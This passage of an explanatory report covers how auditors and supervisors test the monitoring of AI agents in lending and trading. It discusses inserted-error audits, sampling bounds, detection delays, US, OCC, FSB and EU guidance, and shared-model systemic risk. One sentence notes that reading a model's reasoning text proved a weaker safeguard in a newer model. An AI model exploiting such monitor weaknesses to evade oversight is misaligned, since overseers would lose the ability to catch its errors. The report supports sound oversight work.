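The last step is to add a test, which can easily be too narrow. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because one trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The firm restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a line to a checklist, but did not consider whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems. A lender that adds only this borrower's file to its test set would repeat that mistake. It should also add files with other terms that the agent might confuse, and run all the new files first on the preserved faulty version. That version should fail on the adjusted EBITDA files. If it passes, those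 files would not have caught the original error.

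## Judging whether a firm's monitoring is adequate

Board members, auditors and supervisors have to test a lender's monitoring to find out whether it works. Managers could report that software checks every memo, that officers review every alarm and that the agent has made no serious errors this year, even if the monitoring missed most errors.

Supervisors first need to know which systems the firm should be monitoring. According to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, US state supervisors may ask a firm for its software and vendor inventories, its list of approved tools and its records of recent platform changes, even if the firm claims to use no AI. A supplier may have added AI in a routine update, or employees may be using unapproved tools.

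### Inserting known errors

The most direct test is to insert errors and count how many the firm stops. Suppose an auditor adds 60 faulty memos about invented companies to the lender's normal queue, having made sure that none of them can lead to a real offer (the results are invented too):

| Inserted fault | Memos | Raised an alarm | Confirmed by an officer | Stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
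| Adjusted EBITDA instead of the policy's EBITDA | 20 | 20 | 18 | 17 |
| Wrong unit | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| A debt missing from the memo | 20 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 45 | 41 | 39 |

The lender stopped 65% of the faulty memos, but that average depends on the auditor's mix of faults. If all 60 memos had omitted a debt, the lender would probably have stopped about 15%. That estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 cases (95% confidence interval 3% to 38%), but even 38% would be poor.

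The table also shows that 15 of the 17 missing-debt memos the lender failed to stop never triggered an alarm. More training for officers would not help with those, so the lender needs a new check that starts from the debts in the accounts. Every memo with the wrong EBITDA triggered an alarm, but officers dismissed two of the alarms and acted too late on a third.

The staff who run the monitoring shouldn't choose the faults, because they will tend to choose ones they have already written checks for. An auditor can take faults from other firms' failures, such as the mixture of decimals and percentages at AXA Rosenberg. The queue should also contain correct memos about invented companies, since a system that flagged every memo would catch all 60 faulty ones. Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In Panda's tests of financial statements, some inserted errors were recognizable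 by their decimals.

### Estimating how many errors get through

Inserted errors measure how well the lender catches the faults the auditor thought of. To estimate how many real errors remain, the auditor needs a random sample of real analyses.

Suppose experts check 300 randomly chosen analyses and find no errors. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest error rate that would still produce one at least 5% of the time is the solution of:

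(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 1%. For a lender whose agent writes 2,400 memos a year, that could mean up to about 24 wrong memos a year. The true number may be zero, but the sample can't show that.

This calculation assumes that the experts recognise every error. If they find only half, the limit doubles to about 2%. The auditor can estimate how many errors the experts miss by having two of them check some of the same files separately, or by adding a few known errors to the sample.

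A sample with no errors can also miss a problem in one kind of file. If 15% of the lender's files contain both an adjusted and an unadjusted EBITDA, a sample of 300 will include about 45 of them. Even if the auditor finds no errors in those 45, the error rate among such files could still be above 6%. An auditor who suspects that errors cluster in these files should draw a separate, larger sample of them. The auditor should also draw the sample from the system's own log, because a list from the agent's developers may leave out abandoned or corrected cases.

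To judge a detector, the auditor has to sample the analyses it did not flag. In the earlier example of 10,000 analyses, the detector found 45 errors and left 9,457 analyses unflagged. If the auditor checks 300 of those and finds no errors, there could still be about 90 among the rest, so the detector might have caught every error or only a third of them. To rule out more than ten missed errors, the auditor would have to check more than 2,200 unflagged analyses and find no errors. When errors are this rare, it takes much less work to measure the detection rate by inserting errors on purpose.

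### Time to detection

A firm may measure the time to detection from the alarm, which omits the period when nobody knew about the error. The auditor should count from the first wrong analysis and record separately when an alarm went off, when someone read it, when the firm limited the damage and when it corrected past cases. AXA Rosenberg took 26 months to find its error, another five to finish correcting it and five more to tell clients. Faster alarms would have shortened only the first of these periods. Knight Capital received its first warning email about an hour and a half before the market opened, and nobody acted on it.

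The average time to detect a fault can mislead because it leaves out faults the firm has not found. Suppose an auditor inserts ten faults, and the firm finds eight of them after three days on average but has still not found the other two after 90 days. The firm should report the two undetected faults alongside the three-day average.

A delay in detecting errors matters more when the system produces many analyses. If 10% of a lending agent's 200 monthly memos are wrong, each month of delay adds 20 wrong memos. A trading agent with the same fault could place thousands of bad orders in a day, so a detection time that is acceptable for lending may be too long for trading.

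### Records that someone else can replay

An auditor can choose ten past decisions without warning and ask the firm to reconstruct them. For each one, the firm should produce the documents as they were on the day of the decision, the version of the agent, the trace, any alarms and the name of the person who approved the result. Someone who did not build the agent should be able to follow how it got from the accounts to the recommendation. If the firm can do this only for decisions it picks itself, its records are probably incomplete.

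A firm can't rely on rerunning a language model to reconstruct a decision, because the model may give a different answer and the supplier may have withdrawn the version the firm used. The stored trace therefore has to contain the intermediate values from the original run.

### Proof that alarms changed decisions

Hundreds of closed alarms in a log show that staff were busy, but the auditor also needs to know how many of those alarms led someone to correct an analysis, refuse a loan, withdraw a version or reopen old files. If very few did, most of the alarms may have been false, or officers may have dismissed real ones.

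Checking a sample of the dismissed alarms helps to decide between these explanations. Suppose officers confirmed 20 of 543 alarms and dismissed the other 523. An independent expert re-examines 60 of the dismissed alarms and finds that 3 pointed to real errors. At that 5% rate, officers probably dismissed about 26 real errors, more than the 20 they confirmed. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to about 70, but the result is a strong reason to look at how officers review alarms.

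The auditor should also check whether any alarm in the past two years has delayed a launch or held up a profitable loan. If none has, managers may have been lucky, or they may be overruling the people who raise alarms.

### What the US guidance of April 2026 covers

In the United States, the main supervisory guidance on predictive models is SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued on 17 April 2026. It describes ongoing monitoring and also outcomes analysis, which compares a model's output with what happened, for example by backtesting or examining outliers. If this analysis reveals material errors, or persistent deviations beyond the bank's own thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

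The guidance applies the same principles to models from suppliers. A bank may not get a supplier's code or data, but it can still compare the model's forecasts with outcomes. The guidance also describes "effective challenge", in which experts criticise a model and get it changed. These experts need enough independence to stay objective and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. Internal audit judges whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and effective, and generally does not repeat the validation of models.

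The guidance is not binding, and according to its text, non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. An auditor can still use it as a yardstick, and the agencies can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the agencies, supervises national banks. Its bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the agencies' 2011 guidance and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

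The guidance excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, as well as generative and agentic AI. In the lending case, the error therefore began outside the guidance's scope and then became an input to a covered model, the one that estimates default probability. A validator could still catch it, because the guidance recommends critically assessing inputs as part of testing. For excluded systems, the guidance leaves each bank to decide on suitable controls under its own risk management.

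In its bulletin, the OCC promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, "in the near future". Such a request collects views before the agencies decide whether to act, and imposes no rules. In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described it as planned. The agencies do not appear to have published it by late November 2026.

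### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC filled part of the gap on its own by issuing a framework for examiners who assess generative and agentic AI. It calls such AI "Super Intelligence", following the Trump administration's terminology. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, the framework has sixteen components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance.

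The assurance heading is closest to the tests above because it concerns evidence that controls keep working. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists assurance activities such as adversarial testing, independent challenge, audit and using one language model to judge another. Highly autonomous or fast-changing systems may need more frequent audits. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider keeping enough records to reconstruct significant AI actions.

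The framework also takes into account that an agent can cause harm while running without any technical fault. A dashboard that shows only whether the system is online and how fast it responds would have shown no problem throughout the lending case. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that validation at a single point in time may not be enough for a system whose behaviour changes with its prompts or its supplier's updates.

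The framework warns that human reviewers may have so many approvals to process that they have no time to intervene. An auditor can check for this by calculating the officers' average review time per approved memo.

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Greenberg Traurig still advises banks to consider whether their controls address the framework's themes, since examiners will have read it. The framework applies only to banks that the OCC supervises.

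### What supervisors were asking in October 2026

Supervisors had been questioning banks before the framework appeared. In June, according to CNA, US examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, and to describe their guardrails, their suppliers and any "kill switches". By October the questions were more specific. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation were asking banks:

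- what limits they place on AI agents
- how they monitor and approve the agents' actions
- whether they can clearly track and audit an agent's decisions
- what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, and whether people remain involved in key decisions
- how they would shut an autonomous system down
- whether they use technology developed in China

European supervisors, including the Bank of England and the European Central Bank, were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The supervisors feared that rapid advances in AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than expected.

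Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the US agencies either declined to comment or did not respond. The questions about agents focus largely on cyber defence. A bank could answer most of them well and still have an agent that misreads company accounts, because an agent that uses the wrong EBITDA figure stays within its authority and leaves a good audit trail. Asking how many deliberately inserted errors the bank catches would reveal more about its analyses.

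### The international practices and some national ones

The Financial Stability Board (FSB)'s final text of 15 October 2026 has 12 practices. Four concern organisation-wide governance, including the role of the firm's board, clear responsibilities and the ability to learn from experience. The other eight follow a system from first idea to retirement. Those most relevant to errors concern explainability, performance, human oversight, the data the system uses and its suppliers. The FSB said in its draft that the practices were not meant as an international standard or a prescriptive approach. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) describes the final version as a toolkit that firms can tailor to their own risks and that the FSB will update as necessary.

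Regulatory texts differ more in how binding they are than in the practices they describe. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, has model risk principles for banks. The EU has its AI Act, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025.

| | Force | Detection and monitoring | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board, October 2026 | Voluntary | Testing and continuous monitoring in proportion to risk | More explainable systems where feasible, or compensating controls |
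| UK principles, in effect since May 2024 | Supervisory expectations for banks that may use their own models to calculate capital | Independent validation and regular performance monitoring | Poor explainability counts towards a model's complexity, and so towards the scrutiny it gets |
| EU AI Act, in force since August 2024 | Binding law, with duties for high-risk systems due from December 2027 | Logs, human oversight and monitoring in use | People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation |
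| Singapore's proposed guidelines, November 2025 | Guidelines are not law, but the authority can weigh compliance when it assesses a firm | Testing, monitoring and control of changes | Explainability in proportion to risk |

The high-risk category in the EU's Act, the strictest of these texts, would not cover the lending case, because it includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals and the borrower here is a company. A lender could therefore have to keep logs for a small consumer loan but not, under that part of the Act, for a $50m business loan. The Act is designed to protect people's rights, and a lender's own losses are mostly a matter for banking supervisors.

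None of the four sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum time to detection, so a firm can follow all of them and still choose how many errors it is willing to miss.

### Whether the rules should be firmer

The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large financial firms, asked the Financial Stability Board to preserve an approach that is based on principles, proportionate to risk and neutral about technology. In its response to the draft, GFMA (2026) also wrote that authorities should not turn the practices and case studies into prescriptive requirements.

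A good argument for this position is that a required method can become outdated before the rule takes effect. If regulators in 2025 had ordered every bank to monitor agents by reading their reasoning text, banks would now be relying on a safeguard that OpenAI found to be weaker in GPT-6 Astra than in its predecessor. Detailed rules can also cost a small lender more than its errors do. And a firm that has to meet a fixed target, such as detecting 90% of inserted errors, has a reason to insert errors that are easy to detect.

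The first argument for firmer rules is that a firm knows little about the errors it misses. A bank with poor monitoring will find few errors and may conclude that it needs no more monitoring. Voluntary guidance works worst for such a bank, which sees no reason to follow it. An opinion article in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, criticizes the April guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about agents. Another opinion article there, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the exclusion does not remove banks' obligation to address these risks. Both can be right, because a bank can be obliged to address the risks without knowing what would meet that obligation.

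Regulators could require evidence that monitoring works while letting firms choose their own methods. For example, a rule might require a lender to have an independent party insert errors each year, and to report how many of each type it caught and how many false alarms it raised. The supervisor could supply some of the errors to stop firms from choosing only easy ones. This would cost money, and the results would be comparable only if firms faced similar errors. But it would give supervisors data on how well firms detect errors, which they mostly lack now because they rely on descriptions of controls.

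On their own, firms also have too little reason to prevent the harm caused when many lenders make the same mistake at once, because borrowers, depositors and other banks bear part of the cost.

### Errors that many firms share

Suppose 15 of a country's 20 lenders, all the same size, use agents built on the same language model. An update causes them to use adjusted EBITDA wrongly in a tenth of their memos, which lowers each of these lenders' average reported leverage by 2.5%. The lenders' risk managers compare their averages with the industry's. But the industry average has also fallen, by 1.9%, so each of the 15 is only about 0.6% below it. The other five lenders, whose figures are right, are 1.9% above it.

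The lenders that made no error therefore look the most unusual. They also lose business, because companies they refuse can borrow from one of the other 15. Their managers may conclude that their analysis is too strict.

A shared model also makes it more likely that many firms fail at the same time. Suppose each of ten lenders has a 5% chance of a serious fault in a given year. The expected number of lenders with a fault is 0.5 a year, whether or not they share a model. If the faults are independent, the chance that five or more lenders have one in the same year is about one in 16,000. If all ten use the same model and the fault is in that model, they all have it at once, so the chance is 5%.

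In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system, warned that if firms rely on models with a common weakness, many of them could misjudge the same risks and lend too much to the wrong borrowers. The committee compared this with the years before the 2008 crisis, when many institutions underpriced the same risks. It also warned that trading systems with similar models or data could take similar positions and then sell together in a crisis. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board had identified dependence on a few suppliers and correlated behaviour in markets as vulnerabilities.

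Both bodies were warning about what could happen, and neither had evidence that a shared AI error had caused a crisis. Firms that use the same language model can still differ in their instructions, documents and policies. In the lending example, a clear definition of EBITDA in one lender's instructions might have protected that lender from the update.

### Indicators and missing data

In its 2025 report on monitoring AI, the Financial Stability Board suggests that authorities track how critical AI services are to firms, how concentrated the suppliers are and how easily firms could replace them. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most commonly named suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of all the mentions. But counting mentions does not show how many loans depend on each supplier, and a supplier whose model decides on credit matters far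 more than one whose model drafts emails.

Many firms don't know which AI models they rely on. Greenberg Traurig notes that software vendors often build their products on another company's AI, with which the bank has no contract. Three lenders may buy credit software from three vendors and unknowingly use the same language model. Kim and colleagues found that different models can make the same mistakes, so even a full list of models would understate the risk of shared errors. Authorities also can't simply add up national figures, because they define AI differently.

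A more informative indicator would measure the errors directly. A supervisor could send every lender the same invented file, with the figures from the lending case. If only one lender's agent wrongly reports leverage of 3.0 times, the problem is specific to that lender. If 14 of the 20 do so, the lenders share an error that none of them could have recognised by looking at its peers. The supervisor would need new files each time, because suppliers could train later models on the old ones.

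### Limits for the whole market

In trading, shared errors can do harm within minutes, so exchanges set some limits that take effect before anyone has diagnosed the cause. American exchanges halt all trading in shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. In October 2024 the International Monetary Fund suggested that authorities review such circuit breakers, and the deposits traders must provide against losses, as AI's role in trading grows.

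Price limits give people time to find a fault, but they take effect only after prices have moved a long way, whether the cause is a faulty agent or investors responding to real bad news. They may speed up a fall if traders rush to sell before trading stops. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it within days, after it twice ended trading early. Many people blamed the halt for adding to the panic, though the market might have fallen without it.

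Limits on the source of the orders would act earlier. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, fixed loss limits outside the language model removed the agents' effect on a crash, which supports setting such limits at each firm. To contain a fault that several firms share, an exchange would also have to know which orders come from the same model. EU rules already require traders to identify the algorithm behind an order. If traders also had to identify the underlying AI model and its version, an exchange could slow or block new orders from that version while letting firms reduce their positions. Nobody has shown that this would work in a real market, and blocking a widely used model could remove many buyers at once.

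Lending decisions don't all pass through a single exchange, so if a supervisor found a shared error in credit analysis, it would have to contact each lender that used the faulty model version and ask it to hold the affected loans. It could do that quickly only if lenders already kept an accurate record of which model and version produced each analysis.
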